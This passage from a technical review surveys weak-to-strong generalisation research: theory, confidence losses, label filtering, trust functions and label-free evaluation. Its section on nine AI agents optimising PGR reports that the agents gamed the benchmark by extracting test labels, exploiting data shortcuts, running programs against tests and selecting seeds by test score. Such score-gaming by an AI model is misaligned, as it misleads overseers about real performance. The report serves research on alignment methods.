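They model pretraining as finding the direction in which unlabelled data varies most. If this direction is close enough to $v^*$, the student starts in a region where

$$\langle \nabla L_{\text{weak}}(w),\; w-v^*\rangle \;\ge\; \mu\|w-v^*\|^2 - \varphi\|w-v^*\|.$$

When the left-hand side is positive, a small training step on the weak labels moves the student closer to the truth. Here $\mu$ measures how strongly the true loss pulls the student towards $v^*$, and $\varphi$ bounds how much the teacher's errors can distort that pull. The right-hand side is positive when the student is further than $\varphi/\mu$ from the truth. The student therefore improves quickly at first and then levels off at a distance that depends on the teacher's errors.

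The theorem guarantees that the student ends up closer to the truth than its teacher only if the teacher is outside the region. The weak-label gradient is zero at the teacher's own parameters, so if the teacher is inside the region, the inequality places it within $\varphi/\mu$ of the truth, which is a tighter limit than the theorem gives for the student. The region that Yao, Wang and colleagues could prove is small, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees around $v^*$ for three example functions, although in simulations it extended to about 50 degrees.

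Their experiments with language models give more direct evidence. They trained students from 154 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B, using labels from models with about one billion parameters. The students learned to predict which of two replies people found more helpful or which was more harmless. Students from early checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 for Pythia, did worse than their teachers. Students from later checkpoints did better and overtook their teachers, and then the scores levelled off with some fluctuation.

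The student's accuracy correlated more strongly with how well a linear classifier could read concepts from the checkpoint's features than with the pretraining loss. For Pythia on harmlessness, this measure of the features accounted for about 90% of the variation in accuracy. Part of this relation is expected because the students were linear classifiers on frozen features, so the experiments don't show whether a fully fine-tuned student needs equally well-organised features. Still, the result suggests training a linear classifier on the student's pretrained features with some true labels before a weak-to-strong run, which takes little compute. If this classifier does worse than the teacher, there is little reason to expect a student trained on the same features with weak labels to outperform the teacher.

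The papers disagree about whether pretraining is necessary mostly because they study different tasks. Medvedev and colleagues' wide networks can learn their targets from scratch, given enough data, while the task that Yao, Wang and colleagues analyse can't be learned without a good start. Moniri and Hassani prove a result that combines elements of both. Their teacher can learn an easy, task-specific component but not a hard one. The student already has the hard component from pretraining and learns the easy one from the weak labels in a single training step. They warn that too much training on those labels could make the student forget the hard component. The case where pretraining provides a good start seems more relevant to language models, which have to learn a new task from relatively few examples.

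### More labels or longer training

All of these accounts require something to keep the student from reproducing its teacher's labels on new examples. In most of them, the student also learns the truth more easily than it learns the teacher's errors. They differ in what they predict will happen with more weak labels or longer training.

| Explanation | More weak labels | Longer training |
|---|---|---|
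| Correct labels on similar examples | No harm if the student answers consistently | No harm if the student answers consistently |
| Benign overfitting | A gain above a threshold, then probably copying when labels far outnumber features | Little effect once the student fits every label |
| Teacher's penalty too light | A lighter student penalty becomes enough | No effect after convergence |
| Early stopping | Copying remains possible even with unlimited labels | A gain, then a return to the teacher's error |
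| Limited number of labels | A gain, then a loss if labels are the limiting factor | No effect after convergence |
| Easy and hard patches | Memorisation, then a gain that survives full training, then one that may require early stopping | Harmful mainly when data is abundant |
| Pretraining | Improvement up to a limit set by the teacher's errors | In simulations, a gain that slowly disappears |

When the student is much larger than its teacher, the evidence suggests that it first corrects the teacher's errors and later copies them. Burns and colleagues often saw such students' performance decline within a single pass through the reward-modelling data. Benign overfitting alone wouldn't predict this decline, because under that account more labels help until they far outnumber the features. Yao, Wang and colleagues' simulated students also drifted back towards the teacher's error after long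 training. But when teacher and student were close in size, Burns and colleagues' students typically kept improving, so no single account explains every pair.

The guarantee in the argument from similar examples applies only while the student gives similar examples the same answer, so the decline doesn't refute the argument. Long training on contradictory labels could teach the student to distinguish "an incredible burden" from "a horrible burden". Measuring its consistency on paraphrases at several checkpoints would show whether this happens.

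The effect of more labels is less certain. Within a single pass, each new label also means more training, so Burns and colleagues' curves can't separate the two effects. The digit experiment can, but its results are noisy. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language-model distillation by Busbridge and colleagues (2025), in which adding teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage despite a large difference in capacity. That makes an eventual decline credible at scale, but it doesn't show how many labels are too many for another pair of models.

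Someone with a test set of true labels can check whether copying the teacher's errors is hurting a student by training students on a quarter, half and all of the weak labels for the same number of updates, and saving checkpoints along the way. If the last checkpoint improves with more labels, copying isn't yet hurting the student. If the last checkpoint gets worse with more labels but the best one doesn't, the student is copying errors late in training, and stopping earlier would avoid the loss. If even the best checkpoint gets worse, stopping earlier won't be enough.

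## Training choices that narrow the gap

In plain training, the student lowers its loss whenever it reproduces one of its teacher's errors. Researchers have tried to reduce this copying by changing the loss, placing models of intermediate size between teacher and student, preparing the student before it sees any labels, and discarding doubtful labels. Some of these methods have raised PGR greatly, but none has done so on every task.

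### The confidence loss

Burns and colleagues add a second term to the loss that rewards the student for being sure of its own current answer:

$$L_{\text{conf}} = (1-\alpha)\,\ell(f, g) + \alpha\,\ell(f, \hat f),$$

where $f$ is the student's probability of "yes", $g$ is the teacher's, and $\hat f$ is the student's answer turned into a hard label, which is 1 if $f$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The weight $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Cross-entropy is linear in the label, so this is the same as training on the mixed target $(1-\alpha)g + \alpha\hat f$.

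Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 30%, the student gives it 80%, the threshold is 50% and $\alpha$ is 0.5. Then $\hat f$ is 1 and the target is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.65$. Plain training would pull the student down to 30% and reverse its answer, while the confidence loss pulls it only to 65%, so its answer is still "yes". With $\alpha = 0.75$ the target is 82.5%, and training makes the student slightly more confident in "yes", even though the teacher disagrees.

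If the student had started below the threshold, the target would have been 15%. The student can therefore settle at either 15% or 65% on this example. Neither matches the teacher, so the argument that unlimited data produces a perfect copy no longer applies. At 65%, the student's weak-label loss is 0.86, compared with 0.61 for a copy. Its true-label loss is 0.43 instead of the copy's 1.20 if the correct answer is "yes", but 1.05 instead of 0.36 if it is "no". The term preserves the student's disagreements with the teacher whether or not they are correct, so it helps only when the student is usually right where they disagree.

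Two details of the method reduce the risk. Burns and colleagues raise $\alpha$ from 0 to its final value (0.75 for the largest students, 0.5 for the others) over the first 20% of training, so the weak labels have some influence before the student's own answers count. They also set $t$ so that exactly half of each batch counts as "yes". Without such a rule, a student could satisfy the second term by confidently answering "yes" to everything. The rule assumes balanced classes and is practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

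The confidence loss raised median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80% with the smallest teacher and the largest student, but with smaller students it did slightly worse than plain training. It also failed on some datasets where larger models did worse than smaller ones even with true labels.

A wide gap between the models doesn't guarantee that the confidence loss will help, however. Lang and colleagues tested the loss on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, with GPT-2 teaching a model of 14 billion parameters. The teacher scored 64.9%, and the student scored 65.9% without the confidence loss and 62.2% with it. With a better teacher, which scored 78.9%, the confidence loss raised the student's score from 80.9% to 82.5%. The loss probably hurt the student taught by GPT-2 because that student had barely learned the task, so its confident answers were no better than its teacher's.

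Preserving the student's own answers during training can also limit what it learns from the teacher. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* (2024) tried to teach GPT-4o mini a teacher's style of answering without reducing its accuracy. The model's weights weren't available for a custom loss, so the training data included each question twice, once with the teacher's answer and once with the student's own. Accuracy improved, but the student learned less of the style.

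### Intermediate models

On chess puzzles, plain training recovered much less of the gap when the student was far larger than its teacher. Burns and colleagues therefore replaced one large increase in model size with three smaller ones. The teacher labels puzzles to train a somewhat larger model, that model labels puzzles to train a still larger one, and the third model labels puzzles to train the final student. Each step uses 50,000 fresh puzzles. Because the final student trains on the third model's answers, its own answers can differ from the original teacher's without increasing its training loss.

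Suppose the teacher scores 20% and three successively larger models have ceilings of 40%, 60% and 80%. If the largest model is trained directly on the teacher's labels and recovers 5% of the gap, it scores 23%. If each model is instead trained on the labels of the one before it, and each step recovers 40% of its gap, the scores are 28%, 41% and 56%. But the chain does worse if each step recovers 20% and direct training recovers 50%, ending at 41% rather than 50%. This calculation assumes that an intermediate model's labels are as useful as those of any other teacher with the same accuracy, which may not hold if the model has copied errors.

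In the experiment, the chain's accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas accuracy under plain training levelled off. In preliminary tests, the chain improved results only slightly on the language benchmarks and not at all in reward modelling, where the PGR didn't fall as the gap widened. In the conference version, Burns and colleagues also ask whether repeated rounds could lead to model collapse, the deterioration that can occur when models train on other models' outputs.

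Later results with intermediate models are more modest. In *Trust Functions*, Qwen3-14B solved 39.1% of chess puzzles after plain training through a chain of models starting with Qwen3-0.6B, compared with 38.1% when trained directly on Qwen3-0.6B's labels. *A transfer learning framework for weak-to-strong generalization* used GPT-3.5 Turbo as the intermediate model in the style experiment. This preserved some of GPT-4o mini's accuracy, but the student still picked up too many of the weak teacher's faults.

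### Preparing the student before it sees the labels

The weak labels may work poorly because the pretrained model doesn't represent the task prominently. This is plausible for reward modelling, since little ordinary text is about which of two chatbot replies people would prefer. Burns and colleagues therefore used generative fine-tuning, in which the student first learns to predict the conversation text, including the replies people ranked worst. This step doesn't change the weak labels or the loss on them, so any improvement must come from a better starting point.

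This step raised PGR by about 10–20% against the adjusted ceiling. Also stopping training at the best true-label score, which is cheating, brought PGR to about 30–40%. Humans or stronger models wrote some of the replies in the experiment, and their text may contain knowledge that the weak teacher couldn't supply, so the improvement could be smaller in the situation the experiment imitates. Burns and colleagues suggest avoiding this problem by collecting replies only from weaker models.

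Fine-tuning on weak labels can prepare a model to learn from a small amount of better data. Burns and colleagues fine-tuned the model on weak labels, then trained a linear classifier on its features with true labels. The classifier scored 78%, compared with the 72% given earlier for a classifier on the pretrained features. It also clearly beat plain weak-to-strong training, so errors in a student's answers don't necessarily mean that its features are poor. This method only works when some true labels are available.

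### Changes with little or no effect

Many reasonable training changes have failed to narrow the gap. Theory suggests that limiting how closely a student can fit the weak labels may help, but Burns and colleagues found no significant improvement from stronger penalties on large parameters, dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) or LoRA. A loss designed for noisy labels didn't help either, nor did averaging the parameters over training.

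They also had the student rephrase the training examples and penalised it for answering the two versions differently. The argument from similar examples implies that this should help the student correct the teacher's errors, but they found no improvement on the datasets they tried. Perhaps the student was already consistent, or the teacher made the same mistakes on the rephrased examples. The tests were preliminary and not carefully tuned, so they are weak evidence that the methods can't work.

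EleutherAI ran a broader comparison with open models, using Qwen1.5-0.5B as the teacher and Llama 3 8B as the student. Plain training already gave a positive PGR on all 21 informative datasets. The changes to it were:

- adding the confidence loss;
- replacing the hard label in that loss with the student's own probability, which amounts to a penalty on uncertainty;
- training only on examples where the student was unsure;
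- relabelling the data with the trained student and training a fresh copy, twice in a row;
- fitting a simple classifier to the strong model's features and training the student on its predictions;
- removing the 10% or so of examples where such a classifier disagreed most with the weak label.

Only the confidence loss showed possible signs of consistent improvement, and the tests of its average effect, given earlier, were inconclusive. EleutherAI roughly estimates that these two models fall in the size range where the original experiments also found little benefit, so the result doesn't contradict the large effect found for GPT-4. EleutherAI suggests that plain training may already draw out nearly all of the strong model's ability on these tasks. That would explain the failures, but they could also have occurred because the methods are poor at separating right labels from wrong ones.

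### Keeping only the confident labels

To keep the student from learning wrong labels, Burns and colleagues trained it only on the 5–20% of examples in each class on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the labels were very poor, around 60% correct, but stopped helping once they were about 70–80% correct, even though the teachers' confidence was well calibrated.

The labels that a filter keeps are more accurate, but they also tend to belong to easier examples. Burns and colleagues measured the effect of easy training data separately by fine-tuning models on easy chess puzzles with correct answers. The models did well on the whole test set, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than the pretrained model without fine-tuning, and sometimes slightly worse. A filter can therefore raise average accuracy while leaving the student poor at the hard questions, where it was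 most needed.

*How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) found the same trade-off in mathematics and tried to recover the discarded problems. The teacher writes ten solutions to each problem, and its confidence is the share that reach the most common answer. In the first stage, the student trains only on problems where this share exceeds a threshold. In the second, the trained student writes solutions to the discarded problems, the same kind of filter removes those with low confidence, and a fresh copy of the strong model trains on the data kept from both stages.

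The table shows their best results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and on MATH, which is harder. The teachers are chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and the students have about 70 billion. The teacher and ceiling scores in the third row are calculated from the published PGRs.

| Models and test | Teacher | Plain student | First stage | Second stage | Ceiling | Final PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
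| Llama 3, GSM8K | 74.8% | 75.2% | 80.3% | 81.5% | 80.4% | 121% |
| Llama 3, MATH | 23.8% | 27.2% | 34.4% | 35.2% | 33.2% | 121% |
| DeepSeek, GSM8K | 48.4% | 62.4% | 71.1% | 72.9% | 75.7% | 90% |
| DeepSeek, MATH | 11.4% | 16.8% | 21.2% | 21.8% | 19.6% | 127% |

Most of the improvement over plain training comes from the first stage. The second adds 0.6 to 1.8 points. When Shi and colleagues skipped the second stage's filter for Llama 3 on GSM8K, that stage did no better than the first, and usually did worse.

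The results support the view that filtering brings these students close to their ceilings, but the PGRs above 100% are not strong evidence that it takes them clearly past. On GSM8K, Llama 3's lead over the ceiling is about 15 questions out of 1,319, and the leads on MATH are 10 and 11 questions out of 500. The figures also come from whichever of several thresholds scored best on the test questions. When Shi and colleagues retested the DeepSeek student from the last row on 5,000 MATH problems, its PGR fell from 127% to 107%, and the first-stage student's fell from 120% to 99%.

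Raising the filtering threshold past some point made the student worse. Label accuracy kept improving as the threshold rose, but the average difficulty of the MATH problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and counting and probability problems shrank from 10.8% of the data to 4.3%. The best threshold differed between tasks, and Shi and colleagues have no automatic way to choose it. The method also relied on written reasoning. When the GSM8K labels contained only final answers, plain training left the student slightly below its teacher.

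### Learning when to trust the teacher

A teacher's confidence is one clue to whether its label is right. Lang and colleagues use another, the student's estimate of the probability that its own answer is correct. They train the student to make this estimate on science exam questions with true labels. On the weakly labelled questions, they replace the teacher's label with the student's answer wherever the estimate exceeds 80%. They move each remaining label a tenth of the way towards the average label of similar questions, so a label of 30% whose neighbours average 80% becomes 35%.

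The table gives PGRs for a student with 14 billion parameters. Reverse KL is the loss discussed earlier that puts the student's prediction first.

| Teacher and dataset | Plain training | Confidence loss | Reverse KL | Selective training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, SciQ | 46% | 61% | 48% | 65% |
| GPT-2, BoolQ | 4% | −11% | 6% | 15% |
| GPT-2, CosmosQA | 21% | 27% | 31% | 35% |
| Qwen-1.8B, SciQ | 45% | 59% | 50% | 71% |
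| Qwen-1.8B, BoolQ | 18% | 33% | 34% | 41% |
| Qwen-1.8B, CosmosQA | 21% | 21% | 31% | 45% |

Selective training has the highest PGR in every row, but it is the only method here that uses extra true labels. With the Qwen teacher, learning the second task without replacing any labels gave PGRs of 64%, 33% and 30% on the three datasets. The changes to the labels therefore added 6 to 15 points.

The method depends on how well a predictor of the student's knowledge works on a new task. After training on the science exam questions, the predictor had an AUC of 89% on SciQ and 79% on BoolQ. Its AUC on GSM8K was 48%, slightly worse than guessing, although a predictor trained on GSM8K itself reached 69%. Someone who applied the science-trained predictor to mathematics without checking it would replace the teacher's labels almost at random.

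*Trust Functions* trains a small network to estimate the probability that the teacher's answer is correct from the teacher's internal features at the end of that answer. The network learns from questions with true labels and then scores the teacher's answers to other questions. The student trains on the highest-scoring answers. For multiple-choice questions, the paper trained the network on one general-knowledge exam and applied it to five other datasets. With Qwen3-0.6B as the teacher, 98% of the retained labels were correct, although the teacher averaged only 52.6% on the tests.

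OLMo2-13B had hardly improved with plain training on weak labels, and it benefited most from the trust function. It scored 74.7% with randomly chosen weak labels, 77.9% with the best confidence-based selection, 80.9% with the trust function and 81.2% with true labels. Qwen3-14B had less to gain and rose from 86.0% to 87.1%, about equal to its true-label ceiling.

The chess results depended on the models. OLMo2-13B rose from 38.3% to 41.5% but stayed far below its ceiling of 54.5%. The paper's recovery measure is 76% for this student because the untrained model scored zero, but the student's PGR, measured from the teacher's 28.5%, is 50%. Qwen3-14B reached 44.1%, apparently well above its ceiling of 39.9%.

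That ceiling came from training on correct labels without using the trust function to select puzzles. When the student trained on the selected puzzles with correct labels, it scored 43.6%. Nearly all of the lead over the ceiling therefore came from selecting better training puzzles, which would help just as much with true labels. The selected puzzles were easier than average, but this can't be the whole explanation for large students, because Qwen3-14B scored only 35.9% after training on random puzzles with the same range of difficulty.

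Filtering also made intermediate models more useful. In *Trust Functions*, a filtered chain from Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B solved 48.2% of the puzzles, compared with 44.1% for a single filtered step and 39.1% for the unfiltered chain. If each round of filtering removes many wrong labels, the next student is trained on fewer errors.

The labelled questions can come from a different dataset, but the trust function worked much less well when the form of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess. Someone with a few true labels for the target task can use them to set the cutoff. If a share $\hat r$ of the $n$ retained calibration labels is wrong, then for a cutoff fixed in advance the true share is at most

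$$\hat r + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With 5% of 1,000 retained labels wrong and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is 8.9%. In the paper's example, a target of at most 10% wrong labels left 16% of the data. Trying many cutoffs and keeping the most inclusive one that passes weakens this guarantee unless one corrects for the number of attempts.

### A limit on refining labels

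Several of these methods have the strong model rewrite the weak labels, on the assumption that its knowledge will remove the teacher's errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) shows that some error can remain however much data there is. The paper treats the strong model's answers as a mixture of several hidden concepts, such as different personas. It assumes that the strong model can already express the right concept but does so too rarely, and that the teacher's answers come from the right mixture of concepts but contain errors.

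Training directly on the teacher's labels teaches the strong model both the concept and the teacher's errors. Refinement shows the strong model some of the teacher's answers and has it write new ones, which avoids many of those errors, but some of the new answers still reflect the wrong concepts. Suppose the strong model uses the desired persona 20% of the time before seeing any examples, and the teacher's examples are 20 times as likely under that persona as under the alternative. By Bayes' rule, after seeing the examples it uses the desired persona with probability $0.2 \times 20/(0.2 \times 20 + 0.8) = 83\%$. The remaining 17% of the new labels have the wrong persona. Refining more questions in the same way doesn't change that share, but including more informative examples in each prompt would reduce it.

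Somerstep and colleagues prove that a different procedure can converge on the right answers. It identifies the separate concepts in the strong model's output, uses the weak labels only to select the wanted ones, and takes the answers from the strong model. In a small test with GPT-4o mini, they clustered the model's answers and fine-tuned it on the cluster most similar to the teacher's answers. The model learned the persona without losing accuracy, whereas plain training reduced accuracy and refinement transferred only part of the persona.

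The test suited the procedure because it was designed so that the strong model's answers were a mixture of two distinct personas. Somerstep and colleagues say the procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning, where the concepts are hard to separate. Their proof shows that a method can improve on plain training every time and still never reach the ceiling. The remaining error may be small, though, so the proof doesn't rule out a near-perfect result on a particular benchmark.

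### Nine agents that optimised PGR

Wen and colleagues reported the largest improvement, in an experiment where AI agents searched for better methods. The teacher and student were the Qwen models introduced earlier, with about half a billion and four billion parameters, and the main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred. The training data came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and the separate test benchmarks were RM-Bench and RewardBench 2.

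Two of the researchers spent seven days producing the human baseline, the PGR of 0.23 given earlier. They tuned plain training, training on confident labels only, a method that draws labels from the strong model without a teacher, and reinforcement learning that trains the strong model to write critiques that help the teacher.

Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, working 800 hours in total and costing about $18,000. Each had its own workspace and a different, deliberately vague starting direction, and they shared findings and code. Their best method reached a PGR of 0.97. Agents without different starting directions soon converged on similar ideas and, according to Anthropic, reached almost three times the human baseline. The comparison with people is somewhat uneven, since the researchers tuned known methods for a week while the agents could invent new ones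 and had far more working hours.

Wen and colleagues describe five of the agents' methods:

| PGR | What the method changes |
|---|---|
| 0.93 | Finds a pattern in the strong model's features that gives consistent answers when the two replies swap places, favours training examples where this pattern agrees with the teacher, then adjusts the student to be confident and consistent |
| 0.78 | Combines the teacher's label with the strong model's own preference, according to how reliable the teacher seems on that kind of example |
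| 0.75 | Keeps the half of the examples whose weak labels best fit the strong model's features |
| 0.68 | Trains on the teacher's more confident half first, then on everything at a lower learning rate |
| 0.62 | Softens the labels of examples on which the student's loss barely falls during training |

Most of these methods combine familiar ideas. The first averages the predictions of 16 trained models. Averaging would probably help a model trained on true labels too, so if the ceiling came from a single ordinary run, part of the 0.93 reflects averaging rather than better use of weak labels. The third resembles the filters that failed in EleutherAI's tests, but it removes half of the data instead of a tenth, uses additional criteria, and was developed on a different task with repeated access to test scores. The fourth avoids the main drawback of confidence filtering because it brings the hard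 examples back later.

The second method shows how such a combination can correct a label. Suppose the strong model gives reply A a 70% chance of being better, but the teacher chooses B. On pairs like this one, the teacher is estimated to choose B 20% of the time when A is better and 70% of the time when B is better. The new label gives A a probability of

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.2}{0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.7} = 0.40.$$

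If the teacher's choice were nearly uninformative, with rates of 45% and 50%, the new label would give A a probability of 68%, close to the strong model's own estimate. The method then trains the student on these labels, uses the student's predictions to re-estimate the teacher's reliability, and repeats.

The agents also looked for ways to raise the score without solving the problem. Besides exploiting shortcuts in the data and extracting test labels, as described earlier, they ran the coding task's programs against tests to see which were correct, which required neither the teacher nor the student's knowledge. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies with different random seeds, used the one with the best test score to train the next generation, and repeated this. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and patching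 the environment led to new ones.

The best score from a search is inflated even if the agent doesn't cheat. Suppose each measured PGR has a standard error of 0.05 and an agent tries 1,000 variants that are all equally good. On average, the highest score will be about 0.16 above their true PGR. Luck of that size can't by itself raise PGR from 0.23 to 0.97, but a search can also find methods that suit one dataset and one pair of models. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited submissions effectively turned their test set, including the part from other benchmarks, into a validation set.

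Performance on new tasks is therefore better evidence than the 0.97. Wen and colleagues took two of the methods developed on chat data and applied them to checking mathematical solutions and computer programs, retuning only the settings. The better one reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the best human-tuned baseline for code. The other reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance worse on code, because it relied heavily on the strong model's untrained predictions, which were much poorer there. So at least one method did not depend only on quirks of the chat data, but PGR on one task was a poor guide to PGR on another.

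The researchers also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of preferences for helpful replies. It improved the held-out score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls this the agents' most effective method, and The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* repeats that description. But according to the full report by Wen and colleagues, the method tested was the label-combining one, which had a PGR of 0.78 on the chat data. The trial therefore doesn't show whether the method that scored 0.97 would have transferred to production training.

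Wen and colleagues attribute the failure to the strong model's preferences being too weak to correct many labels. In the worked example, if the strong model gave A 50% instead of 70%, the new label would depend only on the teacher's choice and estimated reliability. They obtained these preferences by having the model answer with a single letter, A or B, and didn't try letting it reason first. A better way of asking might make the method work at that scale, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

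## What can be known without true labels

Suppose a company has a teacher, a student and a million unlabelled examples, but no true labels. It can measure agreement, misfit and weak-label loss very precisely, but it can't calculate the gain or the PGR, or train a ceiling model. On a yes-or-no task, the rate at which the student and teacher disagree limits the size of the gain but doesn't show whether it is positive or negative.

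### The same data in two worlds

Li and Cai construct an example in which it is impossible to tell from any amount of unlabelled data whether the student has improved on its teacher. Each input has three independent features, $u$, $z$ and $v$, each equal to $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. Teacher 1 predicts $2u+z+v$ and teacher 2 predicts $-2u+z-v$. The students are linear and can use $u$ and $z$ but not $v$, so they learn $2u+z$ and $-2u+z$. The true label is $\tfrac12u+v$ in one world and $-\tfrac12u-v$ in the other. The table gives mean squared errors.

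| | Truth is $\tfrac12u+v$ | Truth is $-\tfrac12u-v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Student of teacher 1 | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain | −1 | 3 |
| Teacher 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Student of teacher 2 | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Gain | 3 | −1 |

The inputs, the weak labels and the trained students are the same in both worlds, and so is each student's misfit, which is 1. To see what is missing, expand the squares in the definition of gain:

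$$\text{gain} = \|g\|^2 - \|s\|^2 - 2\langle f^*,\, g-s\rangle.$$

For teacher 1 the first two terms are 6 and 5, and anyone can estimate them from unlabelled inputs. The difference $g-s$ is $v$, so the last term depends on the average product of the truth and $v$. That average is 1 in one world and −1 in the other, so the gain is $1-2=-1$ in the first and $1+2=3$ in the second. More unlabelled data improves the estimates of the first two terms but gives no information about the last. Any method that guesses the sign of the gain from such data is therefore wrong at least half the time in one of the worlds.

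Choosing between the two students requires different information. Their errors differ by 4, and which student has the larger error depends on the average product of the truth and $u$. Someone who knows that the truth doesn't involve $v$ can apply the misfit theorem and conclude that both gains are 1, but might still not know which student is better.

The best mixture of the teachers' labels also differs between the worlds. It gives teacher 1 a weight of 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second, and the resulting student has an error of 2. Equal weights give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, and no method can guarantee a lower error without true labels.

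### Assumptions that can replace labels

Several kinds of outside knowledge can narrow the range of possible gains. One is a bound on the part of the truth that the student can't represent. If that part has a root mean square of at most $\rho$ and the misfit is $M$, Li and Cai's result puts the gain between $M - 2\rho\sqrt M$ and $M + 2\rho\sqrt M$. In the example, $M$ and $\rho$ are both 1, so the bounds are −1 and 3, which are the gains in the two worlds. The gain must be positive if the misfit exceeds $4\rho^2$. But $\rho^2$ can't be smaller than the ceiling's error, so choosing $\rho$ requires true labels or experience with similar data.

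Knowing how the teachers learned can also help determine the gain. Suppose a teacher is the best possible fit to the truth using only feature $u$, and it predicts $0.8u$. The truth must then be $0.8u$ plus an unknown part that doesn't involve $u$. A student that shrinks the labels to $0.4u$ has a gain of $-0.4^2 = -0.16$, whatever the unknown part is. If the student's predictions depend on something that every teacher ignores, the gain is no longer known, but students can still be compared if they all depend on it in the same way. Li and Cai describe exact training rules as an idealisation, and nobody has such a rule for a language model.

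With three or more teachers, people often assume that the teachers' errors are independent and infer each one's accuracy from how often they agree. *SALUS* (2026), a system for finding wrong reference answers in database-query benchmarks, combines several unreliable checks with a statistical model of this type. For yes-or-no questions, let $a_i$ be the accuracy of teacher $i$ and $c_{ij}$ the agreement between teachers $i$ and $j$. Independence implies

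$$2c_{ij}-1 = (2a_i-1)(2a_j-1), \qquad\text{so}\qquad (2a_1-1)^2 = \frac{(2c_{12}-1)(2c_{13}-1)}{2c_{23}-1}.$$

If the agreement rates $c_{12}$, $c_{13}$ and $c_{23}$ are 62%, 56% and 54%, and the teachers are better than chance, the formula gives accuracies of 80%, 70% and 60%. But if three teachers are each right 70% of the time and agree with one another on 90% of questions because they share errors, the formula estimates their accuracy at 95%. Shared errors are common among capable models, as the earlier comparisons showed. A student can't serve as one of the three sources, because it learned from a teacher.

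Independent teacher errors wouldn't be enough to choose a student. Li and Cai require each teacher's error to be uncorrelated with the predictions of students trained on the other teachers' labels. With three or more teachers, this determines the comparisons between students up to one unknown number, which a few true labels can supply, but the gains remain unknown.

In practice, choosing a teacher without true labels can still work. Jeon and colleagues had the strong model learn how much weight to give each of several teachers while it trained on their labels. It typically gave the most weight to the most accurate teacher, though it had no information about their accuracy. This is consistent with the two-world example, which shows only that the choice can't be guaranteed to be right. The method probably relied on an extra assumption, that labels which fit the strong model's pretrained features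 well are more likely to be right.

That assumption can fail when a model's own judgement is wrong. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes training on self-generated rewards in which errors build up until the model's judge marks every answer correct. Different training settings can delay this, but they don't provide an outside check.

### What a few true labels can settle

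In the two-world example, a single correct label would be enough to tell the worlds apart, because their true answers have opposite signs for every input. Real problems have more possibilities, but a modest number of true labels is still enough to answer the most useful questions.

The simplest use is to estimate the student's accuracy. If the student is right 80% of the time, 400 randomly chosen questions with true labels give a standard error of 2 points, and 1,600 give 1 point. Testing whether the student beats its teacher can take far fewer labels. When two models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. If they disagree on a share $d$ of questions and the student is right on a share $r$ of those,

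$$\text{gain} = d\,(2r-1).$$

Unlabelled data gives $d$, so people need to label only a random sample of the disagreements. Suppose the teacher's accuracy is 70% and the student's is 75%, and we want an 80% chance of detecting this 5-point gain at the usual 5% significance level. Scoring the two models on separate random samples would take about 1,250 true labels for each. Sampling only the disagreements takes about

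$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{r(1-r)}}{r-0.5}\right)^2.$$

| Student and teacher disagree on | Student is right on this share of disagreements | True labels needed | Unlabelled questions needed to find them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 75% | 30 | 300 |
| 15% | 67% | 70 | 470 |
| 30% | 58% | 280 | 930 |

An exact test needs some true labels. To compare two students, one can label only the questions on which they disagree. This gives the difference in their accuracy but not the accuracy of either, because both can be wrong when they agree. Also labeling a random sample of the questions on which they agree makes it possible to estimate both error copying and each student's accuracy.

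Calculating the PGR still requires training the ceiling model on true labels, often thousands. Anyone who has that many would usually deploy the ceiling model instead of the weak-to-strong student.

Li and Cai prove that, for squared error and linear students, the number of labels needed to find the sign of one gain is proportional to the noise variance divided by the square of the gain, so halving the gain quadruples the number of labels. Finding the signs of many gains at once may take more, depending on how the gains are related. In their simulations with 2 to 256 teachers, the number of labels rose from 175 to 749 when the unknown quantities were unrelated, but stayed between 100 and 110 when they were identical.

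True labels can also set the weights for combining teachers. Because the students are linear in their labels, mixing the trained students is enough, and nobody has to retrain for each candidate mixture. With $n$ true labels, the expected error above that of the best mixture is at most

$$\frac{v^2 d}{n}.$$

Here $d$ is the number of independent directions in which the students' predictions differ, not disagreement as before, and is at most the number of teachers minus one. The constant $v^2$ bounds the average squared label for any input, after subtracting a known reference prediction if there is one. The size of the student's feature set doesn't appear in the limit. In the two-world example with noiseless labels, $d$ is 1 and $v^2$ is 2.25, so 100 labels give a limit of 0.0225, compared with 0.25 for equal weights. No method can improve on the dependence on $d/n$ in the worst case, although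 the constants in the proofs leave a wide gap between the upper and lower bounds.

Whether to use weak labels at all depends on how many true labels are available. Suppose the noise variance is 1, the true function depends on about 200 independent directions of the student's features, $d$ is 4, and the best mixture's error is 0.1 above the student's lowest achievable error. Under Li and Cai's formula, which assumes normally distributed features, choosing a mixture stops being better than training on the true labels alone at around $(200-4)/0.1 = 1{,}960$ true labels.

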